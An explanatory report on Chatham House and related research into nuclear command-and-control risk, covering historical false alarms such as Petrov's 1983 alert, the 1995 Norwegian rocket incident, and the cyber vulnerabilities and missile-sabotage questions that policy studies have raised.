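# Chatham House research on cyber, AI and nuclear command-and-control risk

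## How nuclear launch decisions are made, and the false alarms Chatham House studied

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of an attack, support the decision to use nuclear weapons and carry the order to the forces. A fault in any of these could, in principle, lead a government to launch by mistake. Since 2014, researchers at Chatham House in London have studied how that might happen. They began with past false alarms and crises, and later turned to cyberattack and artificial intelligence.

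Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is a policy institute founded in 1920. It takes no positions of its own, and each paper carries a notice that its opinions are the authors' alone. Patricia Lewis, a nuclear physicist who had directed the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, led its international security research when this work began. Beyza Unal worked with Lewis on the 2018 report on cyberattacks against nuclear weapons systems and later became deputy director of the International Security Programme. She covers nuclear policy, cyber security and NATO. Their co-authors on research into past incidents include Heather Williams, an arms control specialist, Benoît Pelopidas, a scholar of international relations then at Bristol, and the research assistants Sasan Aghlani and Julia Cournoyer.

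### From the sensor to the launch crew

An early warning system consists of satellites and radars that detect missile launches, and centres that interpret their data. Satellites detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile. Ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later, once it climbs above their horizon.

*Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022) relies on Washington Post journalist David Hoffman's account of how the Soviet system handled warnings in 1983. A duty officer supervised the staff who watched the satellite signals. He reported to the headquarters of the warning system. The headquarters reported to the General Staff, which would have consulted the country's leader about retaliation. Estimates of the time available for all these steps range from eight to fifteen minutes.

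The Russian president uses a briefcase, the Cheget, to transmit permission to launch, but does not fire the missiles himself. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces, wrote in 2003 that no missile can be launched without the military, starting with the crews at the General Staff's command posts. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase too, and scholars disagree about whether one briefcase is enough for a valid order.

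Any single sensor can be wrong, so warning centres follow dual phenomenology, the rule that two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellite and radar, must confirm an attack. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) describes an American false alarm, caused by a faulty computer chip, that a cross-check of this kind exposed. At 2.26 in the morning on 3 June 1980, General William Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that the Soviet Union had launched 220 missiles. A second call put the figure at 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski was due to inform Carter, Odom rang again to say that no other warning system had detected the missiles.

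Waiting for a second sensor takes time, and states differ in how much confirmation they want. A state with a launch-on-warning posture would fire on early indications. A launch-under-attack posture also keeps weapons ready to fire within minutes, but requires more warning information first. The choice affects strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more arms. Rivals know that a government that expects to lose its missiles on the ground has a reason to fire before the second sensor reports.

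### Thirteen cases, or twelve

Lewis and colleagues looked for incidents in which someone considered using nuclear weapons and misjudgment or misperception nearly led to their use. They left out accidents with the weapons themselves. They also left out the 1961 Berlin crisis, because they judged that deliberate hedging on both sides had driven it. Thirteen cases remained.

| Date | Incident | What happened |
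|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | Soviet submarines near Cuba | Moscow did not pass on a US notice about practice depth charges |
| 27 October 1962 | "Black Saturday" | A US spy plane strayed over Soviet territory, and US fighters with nuclear missiles took off to escort it home |
| 27 October 1962 | British nuclear forces | Bombers and missiles went to high alert |
| 22 November 1962 | Penkovsky warning | A Western agent's signal of a Soviet attack arrived after his arrest |
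| October 1973 | Arab–Israeli war | Israel's defence minister proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration |
| 9 November 1979 | US warning centre | Exercise data entered the live system |
| 3 June 1980 | US warning centre | A computer chip failed |
| 25–26 September 1983 | Serpukhov-15 | Soviet satellites registered five missiles that did not exist |
| 7–11 November 1983 | Able Archer 83 | NATO rehearsed nuclear release while Moscow feared a first strike |
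| August 1991 | Soviet coup | Plotters took President Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase |
| 25 January 1995 | Norwegian rocket | Russian operators took a research rocket for a missile |
| May–June 1999 | Kargil crisis | Pakistan moved nuclear weapons out of storage during fighting in Kashmir |
| December 2001–October 2002 | India–Pakistan standoff | A million soldiers stood ready for ten months |

*12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016), a shorter version for general readers, lists one fewer case. Lewis and Aghlani do not explain the difference, but a comparison of the two lists shows that they combined the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 into a single entry. The other eleven entries match.

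Only four of the thirteen cases began with a warning system that seemed to show an attack. The rest are mostly crises in which forces stood on alert and messages went astray. Most of the cases occurred at times of tension. Very few people made the decisions, they had little time, and often someone else had information they needed. The Soviet submarines are the clearest example. Washington told Moscow that it would drop practice depth charges to force submarines to the surface, but nobody told the crews. Captain Valentin Savitsky of B-59, which carried nuclear torpedoes, was out of contact with the General Staff. He thought that war might already have begun and wanted to fire. Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer aboard, persuaded him to wait for instructions.

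Lewis and colleagues' best-known finding, drawn from incidents like this, is that individual judgment has several times prevented escalation, often against protocol. The case of Gervase Cowell, head of the British intelligence station in Moscow, fits this exactly. He received the signal that Oleg Penkovsky was supposed to send before a Soviet attack, guessed that the Soviets had caught Penkovsky and broken his code, and, against protocol, did not pass the warning to London. Other cases fit less well. On B-59, a nuclear launch required three officers to agree, so Arkhipov's caution was within the rules. Cross-checking ended the 1980 alarm. In the case of British nuclear forces, the evidence shows a high state of readiness, with nobody about to launch.

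Lewis and colleagues treat risk in the 2014 study as probability multiplied by consequence. They conclude that the probability of inadvertent use is above zero and higher than people had widely assumed. The cases support the claim that it is above zero. Showing that it is higher than assumed would require figures for both the true probability and the assumed one, and Lewis and colleagues accept that nobody will ever quantify how close the world came. They add that secrecy left many cases poorly documented, and that the thirteen may be the full list or only part of a longer one.

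### September 1983: five missiles on a screen

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off at Serpukhov-15, the control centre southwest of Moscow for the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites. The console showed one American intercontinental missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had to verify the warning and give his superiors an assessment.

Other satellites in the constellation agreed with the first, but this confirmed the warning only weakly because they were sensors of the same kind. Petrov had no supporting data from radar, and bad weather ruled out a visual check. He knew that Soviet doctrine expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and he doubted that they would all come from one base. The Soviet Union had also rushed Oko into service, and he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. The reliability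 rating bothered him too. According to Unal and colleagues, the console gave the highest rating, 3, which should not have been possible in those conditions, though Lewis and colleagues quote a 2004 interview in which Petrov put the rating at two. He later described the odds that the attack was real as 50/50 and spoke of a funny feeling in his gut.

In both studies' accounts of the night, Petrov reported a false alarm. In the findings chapter of the 2014 report, however, Lewis and colleagues refer to his "decision not to report the incident as a false alarm" and use him as an example of an officer who withheld information. On the same page, they again say he reported a false alarm. This looks like a drafting slip, and there is another close by, where they link Brzezinski's telephone calls to the 1979 alarm instead of the one in 1980. The difference between the two versions still matters, because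 superiors can question an officer's professional opinion that an alarm is false, but an officer who keeps quiet takes the decision away from them.

Some details cannot be confirmed, because the account of what Petrov told his superiors is his own and he kept no log. He was reprimanded for that omission. The system may also have alerted the General Staff automatically before he made up his mind, in which case he was advising people who already had the warning.

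Whether later checks would have stopped the alarm without Petrov is unknown. Unal and colleagues write that it could very easily have ended in nuclear war, but their own evidence supports a weaker claim. They report that the Soviet Union probably had a launch-under-attack posture, which required more than a satellite warning, and that radars would have found nothing, because the satellite's infrared sensors had detected reflected sunlight. The General Staff also had experience of the system failing, and Lewis and colleagues allow that someone further up might have reached Petrov's conclusion. Stopping the alarm early still mattered a great deal in a month of extreme tension.

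### January 1995: a letter that went missing

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier Norwegian research rockets and used the first stage of a retired American tactical missile. On radar it resembled a Trident II, the nuclear missile that American submarines carry. Operators at the Olenegorsk radar station in northern Russia mistook it for a Trident and passed on a warning.

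The alarm arose because the operators had not been told about the launch, not because anything had malfunctioned. On 21 December 1994 the Norwegian foreign ministry had written to neighbouring states, including Russia, with the launch site, the predicted impact areas and a launch window from 15 January to 10 February. By one account the Russian foreign ministry failed to forward the letter to the military, and by another it was lost in the post. The 1988 agreement under which Washington and Moscow notify each other of missile launches did not cover a scientific rocket.

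Relations between Russia and the West were good at the time, unlike in 1983, so the case shows that misreading can happen without a hostile climate. Russian officers still considered hostile explanations, including an electromagnetic pulse meant to blind their radars before a larger strike.

President Yeltsin's role is the best-known part of the story and the least certain. In the 2014 account, he learned of the launch within minutes, received his briefcase and followed the rocket's path by telephone with General Mikhail Kolesnikov until they could see that it would land outside Russia. In 2022, Unal and colleagues were much more cautious, writing that it is not clear when Yeltsin became involved. They cite confidential interviews with experts, some of whom suggested that officials staged the activation of the briefcase the next day to show off the readiness of the forces. If that is right,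 the alarm may have gone no further than the military.

### Bias, noise and intuition

Unal and colleagues use psychological biases to explain why people read the same warning differently. One is confirmation bias, the habit of interpreting new evidence to fit an existing belief, which they see in Operation RYaN. This Soviet intelligence effort of the early 1980s looked for preparations for a Western first strike, and KGB officers in Britain had orders to watch blood banks for rising stocks. Collectors who assume an attack is coming will take almost any change of routine as a sign of it. Conformity bias, the readiness to follow superiors without question, is also a hazard in a military hierarchy.

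Noise is variation in the judgments that equally qualified people make from the same facts, as when judges pass very different sentences for the same crime. Given identical readings, one duty officer will alert the General Staff and another will not.

To explain intuition, Unal and colleagues use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Experts tend to have better intuitions than lay people because experience has taught them which cues matter, but people without expertise can also have confident hunches. The researchers see both kinds of thinking in Petrov. Deliberate thinking seems to explain most of what he did, since he counted the missiles, looked for radar data and remembered what doctrine predicted. The psychology comes from other fields, and they did not test duty officers, so describing an officer's thinking as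 intuitive or deliberate is an interpretation of a past case.

Their main practical proposal is training. Besides drilling the checklist, duty officers should learn about biases, practise critical thinking in a crisis and mentally rehearse bad scenarios, as some surgeons do before an operation. The researchers recommend checklists and standard procedures to reduce noise, yet they credit Petrov with a good outcome "in spite of the standard operating procedures", and they do not resolve this tension. Officers given more freedom to dismiss alarms they believe are false could also dismiss a real one.

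The second proposal is for risk reduction centres. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up a pair of them to exchange notifications, including of missile launches. Russia and Norway have no such centres. Unal and colleagues want them set up between nuclear-armed states and states without nuclear weapons, and the 1995 false alarm is a good argument for doing so. But a centre would have helped then only if it had a working line to the radar operators, since the Norwegian letter may well have reached Moscow without being passed on to them.

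Messmer, Cournoyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing nuclear weapons risk*, develop the training idea further. They consulted 35 former officials and experts from 13 countries, and interviewed at length eight people who had held senior posts in their states' nuclear decision-making. Overconfidence came up repeatedly, for instance in the belief that leaders could control escalation once a war had started. The remedies include exercises any ministry could run. In a premortem, a group imagines that its plan has already failed and works backwards to the causes. In a calibration test, officials judge whether statements are true and say how sure they are, then find out how often their certainty was justified. Another remedy is for junior staff to give their views before senior staff do.

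They also list receiver operating characteristic curves among the tools for reducing error. These curves plot the share of real attacks that a warning system or officer would catch against the share of harmless events that would trigger an alarm. Lowering the threshold for an alarm raises both. Only better sensors or better judgment can improve one without worsening the other, which is the argument for training.

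Messmer and colleagues gathered opinions and did not measure whether the training helps groups make better decisions. Some of the former officials warned them that the most senior people often think they need no training.

### How near were the near misses?

Some historians think that near misses in general have been exaggerated, and they make this case most strongly about Able Archer 83. In that exercise, NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, using new message formats and long radio silences, while Soviet intelligence was looking for such signs. Soviet air units in Eastern Europe went to higher readiness. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, noticed and advised against raising the American alert in response. He later wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised had he known the full scale of the Soviet measures.

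The historian Simon Miles called his 2020 article on the episode "The War Scare that Wasn't". Some testimony in the 2014 study supports this view. General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the Soviet General Staff, said that nobody at its headquarters believed a nuclear strike was imminent. General Ivan Yesin remembered it a little differently, saying they knew it was an exercise but could not fully exclude an attack. Soviet leaders' memoirs hardly mention the episode. The evidence on the other side includes the military movements, which did take place, and a 1990 review by a US presidential advisory board that took the Soviet fear seriously. Much of the Soviet record remains closed.

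Unal and colleagues acknowledge the debate over what counts as a near miss but write that it "is not pertinent" to a study of complexity and alternative pathways.

Some of the lessons in *Too Close for Comfort* hold even if the incidents came less close to war than it suggests. Petrov's case can show how an officer handles an ambiguous alarm, because nobody disputes that he received one and had to respond. The lesson of Norway's letter giving notice of its 1995 rocket launch holds even if Yeltsin never touched his nuclear briefcase. But the paper also traces how each incident might have led to war, and here the disputed facts matter a good deal. If Soviet leaders never thought an attack was coming in November 1983, a higher American alert would have been less likely to alarm them, and Perroots's restraint averted much less. The paper takes a side in this dispute by stating that a nuclear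 attack "could easily have been provoked" during that month's NATO exercise. Its advice against large exercises in tense periods depends on the same disputed fear, though it may still be sensible, since giving notice of an exercise takes little effort.

Even if every historian agreed that all thirteen incidents were close, the evidence would have another weakness. Each incident ended without a nuclear explosion, as has every crisis since 1945, so the cases cannot show how often human judgment fails. They show that judgment can work, and they naturally highlight the people whose judgment did. Lewis and colleagues recognise this problem to some extent, since they ask how long judgments can go on favouring caution.

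Unal and colleagues also describe a case in which human judgment failed, though only as background to the Petrov case. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, a Korean airliner drifted off course into Soviet airspace. Ground controllers had been tracking an American surveillance plane nearby and mistook the airliner for it. A Soviet fighter pilot followed the airliner and reported its flashing lights. This changed nobody's mind on the ground, and he was ordered to fire. All 269 people on board died. Like Petrov, the people on the ground were working in the Soviet Union amid suspicion of the United States, but they reached the opposite judgment.

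Counting such outcomes properly would require something like the "noise audit" that Unal and colleagues mention as a remedy for inconsistent decisions. Researchers would give many duty officers the same simulated warnings, some genuine and some false, and record how many of each the officers passed on.

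## The 2018 report on cyberattacks against nuclear weapons systems

The false alarms of 1980, 1983 and 1995 were accidental, caused respectively by a failed chip, sunlight reaching a satellite's sensors and a lost letter. In *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, Unal and Lewis (2018) considered what could happen if somebody caused such an error on purpose.

Unal and Lewis point out that engineers designed the first nuclear weapons systems when computers could do little, and gave no thought to hostile software. Armed forces have since added digital parts, and each one may give an attacker another way in. Unal and Lewis think computers worsen the existing danger of a mistaken launch, and that an intruder could also leave a government unsure whether its own weapons would work.

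### What an intruder could reach

Unal and Lewis list 13 areas that an attacker might exploit. Four are communication links: between command centres, between the command centres of allies, from command stations to missiles, and from missiles back to the stations. Five concern the data that missiles and their carriers need, such as target coordinates, weather and a submarine's position. The rest are intelligence centres, transport, laboratories and assembly plants, and robotic systems. Oddly, early warning satellites and radars have no entry of their own, although much of the argument depends on them. Unal and Lewis discuss them separately.

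An attacker who reaches one of these areas can alter the data a system receives (data manipulation), block its signals (jamming) or feed it false signals that look genuine (spoofing). Operators will usually notice jamming, because a link goes dead. Spoofing is more dangerous because they have no obvious reason to doubt what they see. Spoofing is also older than the internet. In the early 1960s, the United States fed false images to Soviet air-defence radars in Cuba to find out how good the radars and their operators were.

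An intruder might also plant malicious software in peacetime and set it to act only when a launch order arrives, so a government could go for years without knowing that it had lost control of a system.

### Why two alarms may be no better than one

Dual phenomenology, which means checking one kind of sensor against another, is the main protection against a false warning. Unal and Lewis point out that it fails if an attacker has interfered with the communications it relies on.

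Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in a million, and that each sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000. Over 100 million days, a single sensor would detect 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. About 9% of its alarms (99 out of 1,099) would therefore be genuine.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

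chance of attack, given an alarm = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance of an attack that day, d is the share of attacks that the sensor detects, and f is its false alarm rate. When two independent sensors both raise the alarm, d becomes d² and f becomes f². Squaring 99% gives about 98%, while squaring 1 in 100,000 gives 1 in 10 billion. If one intruder or one flaw can set off both sensors, the false alarm rate doesn't shrink this much.

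| Invented case, over 100 million days | Real attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 1,000 | about 9% |
| Two independent sensors, both alarming | 98 | 0.01 | about 99.99% |
| Two sensors, with a shared cause of false alarms on 1 day in 100,000 | 98 | 1,000 | about 9% |
| Two sensors, with a shared cause on 1 day in a million | 98 | 100 | about 49% |

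In the last case, the shared fault occurs about once in 2,700 years, and there is still at most a 50% chance that two alarms together indicate a real attack. Two alarms are convincing only if a shared fault is much rarer than a real attack.

An intruder can also time a forged alarm to coincide with a crisis. If a crisis raised the chance of attack to 1 in 1,000, an alarm from a single sensor would be about 99% likely to mean a real attack. Leaders would then have good reason to believe a forged alarm, unless they also took into account that forgery is more likely during a crisis. This supports Unal and Lewis's view that cyberattacks are most dangerous when tension is already high.

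The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, specifies that the two sources work on different physical principles. This protects against natural causes of error, since sunlight that causes a false reading on an infrared satellite will not cause one on a radar. It does not protect against someone who alters the data after both sensors have reported. The American false alarm of 1979 began at that later stage, when exercise data entered the live system. Telephoning the radar crew would be a better check than reading a second sensor's report on the same screen.

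### Contractors, chips and air gaps

Private companies do much of the work on American and British nuclear weapons, and Unal and Lewis regard them as another route for cyberattacks. Intruders breached General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman several times in 2010, and attacked Lockheed Martin in 2011. Companies often keep quiet about breaches because they fear for their share price and reputation, which makes it hard for governments to judge the damage. No intruder reached a nuclear weapon in these cases, which would be much harder than stealing files from an office network.

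Auditors have since found the kind of weaknesses that worried Unal and Lewis. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, examined the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads. Gaps in oversight left the agency with little assurance that subcontractors were protecting sensitive information. According to FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*, the agency had fully adopted only four of six basic security practices on its ordinary computers. It had no strategy for managing cyber risk in the weapons' information technology.

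Computer chips are harder to check than contractors. A chip tampered with at the factory may leak data while seeming to work normally, corrupt the data passing through it, or stop working. Unal and Lewis want security built into the design of every component, but most countries buy their chips on the world market and have to rely on testing and on their suppliers' honesty.

Many military systems rely on an air gap, the physical separation of a computer system from the internet and other outside networks. Unal and Lewis consider air gaps unreliable, and their best evidence is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges. The centrifuges' control system had no internet connection, so the software reached it on a thumb drive. They also cite two laboratory demonstrations. In 2014 researchers used radio signals to link an isolated network to a mobile phone, and in 2016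 a team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel extracted data from an isolated computer through the sound of its cooling fans.

The two demonstrations are weaker evidence than Stuxnet because the isolated computer in each already had malicious software on it. They show how secrets might leak out, not how an attacker gets in. Submarines are a more practical concern. A submerged submarine has little contact with outside networks, but technicians connect equipment to it when it returns to port for maintenance. Unal and Lewis recommend several layers of security rather than relying on the air gap. The gap is still worth having as one of those layers, because it forces an attacker to find a person, device or component to carry the software across.

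### How good is the evidence?

Unal and Lewis worked from open sources and from a meeting at Chatham House in July 2017 that brought together specialists in nuclear weapons, cyber security and artificial intelligence. They acknowledge that most of their information on command and control is American, because other nuclear-armed states publish very little. They did not systematically interview serving or former officials, and suggest that future research do so.

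Two of the report's most striking examples rest on press articles. The first is a reported hack in 2015 of German Patriot missiles stationed in Turkey, for which the report cites two technology news sites. Patriot is a conventional air-defence system, so even a confirmed hack would be only indirect evidence about nuclear weapons. The second is the claim that the silos of America's Minuteman missiles are particularly vulnerable and that an internet connection could have disrupted the missiles' guidance. For this, the report cites a newspaper opinion article by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, rather than the government review he described.

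The claim that modernisation adds risk has better support. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reports that officials at the warhead agency told GAO that current American nuclear weapons contain little vulnerable information technology because they are so old. Weapons due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. However, this evidence concerns the bombs and warheads, not the networks that command them.

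Unal and Lewis chose not to rank the 13 areas because, they argue, a successful attack on any of them could compromise an entire system. That claim seems too strong, since false weather data might spoil a missile's aim, but a forged warning of attack could start a war. Without a ranking, a defence ministry cannot tell which problem to fix first. Unal and Lewis also describe the likelihood of attempted attacks as relatively high and rising, but accept that the probabilities are hard to quantify.

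Some details are wrong. Unal and Lewis write that WikiLeaks revealed Presidential Policy Directive 20, President Obama's secret 2012 order on cyber operations, but the *Guardian* published it in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. They also describe a Russian unmanned submarine that can launch ballistic missiles. The vessel, which the Pentagon called Kanyon and Russia now calls Poseidon, is closer to a very large nuclear-powered torpedo that would carry its own warhead to the target. They present extremely low frequency radio as a current American link to submerged submarines, though the US Navy closed its transmitters for those frequencies in 2004.

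Another mistake affects the report's advice to planners. It says that nine nuclear-armed states produce at least 18 scenarios with an aggressor and a defender, but this counts each state once in each role, and a scenario needs two states. Nine states form 36 pairs, or 72 if it matters which one attacks. Terrorists and other outsiders would add more. None of these errors undermines the main argument, but this one leaves planners with a quarter of the scenarios they would need to consider between states.

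### Four scenarios from the Nuclear Threat Initiative

Eight months later, a group in Washington reached similar conclusions by a different route. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, had assembled former officials, retired commanders and technical experts, among them a former head of US Strategic Command. In June 2017 they examined four scenarios, which Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, set out in detail:

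- Warning systems show a nuclear attack that is not happening.
- An attack cuts communications between leaders, their forces or foreign counterparts.
- Someone plants a flaw in a weapon through the supply chain.
- Thieves use a cyberattack to defeat the security around a weapon.

These scenarios are narrower than Unal and Lewis's list and more useful for setting priorities, because Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer say which dangers they find more credible. For example, they consider a forged launch order less credible than the other scenarios. They also observe that even a believable false claim to have planted malicious software could do harm.

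The report argues largely by analogy. It states that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system, and uses accidents to show what one might do. In 2010, a hardware failure cut contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for about 45 minutes. In 2003, a computer worm disabled safety displays at an Ohio nuclear power station for five hours. These accidents prove that such failures can happen, but do not show whether an outsider could cause one on demand.

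The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was similarly pessimistic in 2013, concluding that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work under attack by a sophisticated opponent. The Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy described the command system as "assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer reply that such a statement can be true only at the moment someone makes it.

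### What they recommended, and what governments have done

Unal and Lewis want leaders to have more time to decide, and they want more people to share responsibility for the decision. They call for backup systems, with analogue channels alongside digital ones, and for hotlines between governments to deal with cyber incidents. They also recommend exercises that combine doubtful information with short deadlines. Presidents and prime ministers should take part themselves rather than send deputies, since they are the ones who would have to decide.

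The least progress has been on decision time. The measures the Congressional Research Service describes would better protect American systems, but none would give a president more time to decide. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think extra time may be the only way to compensate for the cyber threat, because no improvement in security would let leaders rule out interference.

The group debated, but did not settle, whether a president who receives a warning should be able to order delayed retaliation. It would begin after perhaps ten hours, and only if a nuclear attack had been confirmed. The order would preserve deterrence even if the president died, and the president could cancel it if the warning proved false. Opponents feared that such an order would be too easy to give and might be hard to reverse. If news of it leaked, another country might strike first.

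The United States is buying replacements and backups for its NC3 systems, including new communications satellites and a new airborne command post. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of maintaining and modernising NC3 at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034. Breaking Defense's *Congress Fears DoD Not Prepared For NC3 Cyber Attacks* (2020) reports that Lieutenant General James Dawkins, then in charge of nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, also wanted to link the new nuclear network to the one that joins conventional sensors and weapons. Extra links provide other ways to deliver a message if one fails, but they also give an intruder more places to start.

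The hotline proposal had a precedent that Unal and Lewis do not mention. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a direct line for cyber incidents and to send related notices through their nuclear risk reduction centres. Governments rarely disclose whether their leaders take part in exercises.

Secrecy makes wider progress hard to judge. In July 2026, a member of parliament asked how the British government was keeping its nuclear deterrent secure. The Ministry of Defence gave no details, citing national security, and referred only to "rigorous oversight and assurance" and to the Defence Nuclear Security Regulator (UK Parliament, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

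American officials disclose more about their procedures, but not about the results. In January 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General opened an audit into whether the Pentagon has done enough to reduce cyber risks to its high-risk NC3 systems (*Project Announcement*, 2026). The public may never see the findings. The same office completed an evaluation of nuclear command after an attack in June 2025 and released none of it.

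Congress's defence act for 2024 also required the Pentagon to base its defences on the specific threats to NC3. Two years earlier, Congress had ordered an independent "fail-safe" review of safeguards against unauthorised or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review* says the organisation had campaigned for one since 2020, citing a similar review in the early 1990s whose proposals the government later carried out. The Congressional Research Service records the new review's mandate but no outcome.

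The oldest of these measures is an annual assessment of how well NC3 would withstand a cyberattack. The U.S. Code's *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system* requires commanders to state how confident they are in the deterrent against a "top tier cyber threat". The first assessment is secret, but Breaking Defense reported in December 2020 that Congress had responded to it by demanding a plan and timetable for carrying out its recommendations, which suggests that the assessors found real problems. Congress ordered the assessments in December 2017, a month before Unal and Lewis published their report, so the report cannot have prompted the law.

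### Who could carry out such an attack

In *Cyber Armageddon*, an article published in March 2018, Unal argued that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would require "extraordinary state-level capabilities". The attacker would have to exploit several weaknesses to get into closed networks, physically or remotely. An insider could make this easier by planting software that stayed hidden for months or years.

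In the January report, Unal and Lewis also treated other states as the biggest threat, but they worried about growing cooperation between hackers and organised crime. Their examples include drug smugglers who worked with hackers to get into the container system at the port of Antwerp. The case shows that criminals can hire technical skill, but not that they could hire enough to break into a missile network, which is a far harder target than a port's computers.

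An attacker needs a motive as well as the ability. A nuclear-armed state has little reason to fake signs that it has launched a missile attack, because it would be the target of any retaliation. For this reason, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer judge that a false warning would most plausibly come from a third country or a non-state group. The attackers with the strongest motive to fake a warning are therefore probably not the most capable ones.

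Advances in AI could narrow that gap. AI systems have become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws since 2018, so an attack requires less expert labour. But getting into a closed network may still take a bribed technician, a tampered component or a few minutes with a maintenance laptop, none of which software skill alone can provide. Unal's judgment therefore looks more secure on access than on expertise. Old equipment also offers some protection, but replacing it will give AI systems more to attack.

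## Missile sabotage and the networks NATO shares

The best-known reported cyberattacks on a rival's missiles are American "left-of-launch" attacks, meant to disable a missile before launch. Lewis and Unal have asked how a government might react if it thought its missiles had been sabotaged. Chatham House researchers have also studied NATO, whose conventional and nuclear forces depend on some of the same satellites and networks.

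### North Korea and Iran

In March 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon, about three years earlier, to step up cyber and electronic strikes on North Korea's missile programme. The strikes were aimed at "sabotaging test launches in their opening seconds", according to a passage quoted in Waxman's *Cyber-Ops and North Korean Missile Systems* (2017). Officials would discuss the approach only in general terms. Task & Purpose's *Is The Pentagon Really Sabotaging North Korea's Missile Tests With Cyber Attacks?* reported that the head of the Missile Defense Agency told senators such methods were "game-changing". It also reported that when an interviewer asked President Trump about a run of failed North Korean tests, he said he would rather not discuss it.

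Nobody has shown publicly that the cyber attacks on North Korea's missiles worked. The argument that they did is based on how often the missiles failed, and when. The Nautilus Institute's *Could cyber attacks defeat North Korean missile tests* quotes the Times's figure of an 88% failure rate for the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea's missile program shaken* adds that failures usually become rarer as engineers gain experience, but North Korea's troubles began after it had made reliable missiles for decades.

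The 88% failure rate comes from only eight flights, seven of which failed. If such a missile normally failed half the time, chance alone would produce a record that bad about 4% of the time. If it normally failed 70% of the time, which is possible for a new design rushed into testing, that probability would be about 26%. The Musudan also attracted attention because it had failed so often, which makes chance a better explanation than these figures suggest.

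Jeffrey Lewis, an American nuclear weapons specialist (not Patricia Lewis of Chatham House), attributed the story of US sabotage to "rumor and fantasy". Lewis (2017), in *Is the United States Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?*, denied that North Korean missiles in general were failing at a terrible rate. Ordinary faults can also come in clusters. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Left of Launch* (2017) gives the example of Russia's Bulava, a submarine-launched missile whose repeated test failures seem to have had domestic causes. None of the experts who spoke to Axios for *Experts say the U.S. could have cyber sabotaged North Korea's missile* could say for certain that sabotage had happened.

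Lewis and Unal (2019) write in *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems* that the campaign began with President George W. Bush's request to infiltrate North Korea's missile supply chain. They also mention a claim that hacking caused a failed test in 2012. A North Korean long-range rocket did fail that April, but the same type put a satellite into orbit in December. North Korea successfully tested intercontinental missiles in 2017, so sabotage at most delayed the programme.

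The Iranian case dates from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone and Trump called off a retaliatory missile attack. Reports then emerged that the United States had launched cyberattacks on Iranian weapons systems to prevent missile launches against American forces in the region. An Iranian minister said American cyberattacks had failed. Outsiders could not tell whether this was true, because Iran did not try to fire at American forces at the time.

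### Two ways sabotage could lead to war

Lewis and Unal consider it "somewhat irrelevant" whether the North Korean operation was real or a bluff. A government that believes its missiles may be compromised loses confidence in them either way. In a crisis, it may expect its rival to disable them first, by cyberattack or bombing. It may then fire them rather than lose them, even if it does not want a war.

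This reasoning also requires that the missiles be more likely to work today than tomorrow. Suppose a government has ten missiles and thinks that five would work. If it expects five to still work next week, it gains nothing by hurrying. If it expects only one to work next week, it would lose four working missiles by waiting. Malicious software already inside a missile would disrupt an early launch as much as a late one, so the pressure to fire comes from fear of future sabotage. Lewis and Unal do not distinguish this fear from suspicion of past sabotage.

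Suspicion of past sabotage could still make a war worse. A commander who wants a 90% chance that at least one missile will work needs one missile if each is 90% reliable, but eleven if each is 20% reliable and they fail independently.

Sabotage that the victim does not suspect creates a different danger. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) examines a crisis in which two nuclear-armed states each try to make the other back down. According to its summary, nuclear deterrence relies on states openly displaying their power and making threats, while cyberattacks rely on secrecy and surprise. An attacker has to keep quiet because a victim who learns of a flaw can repair it.

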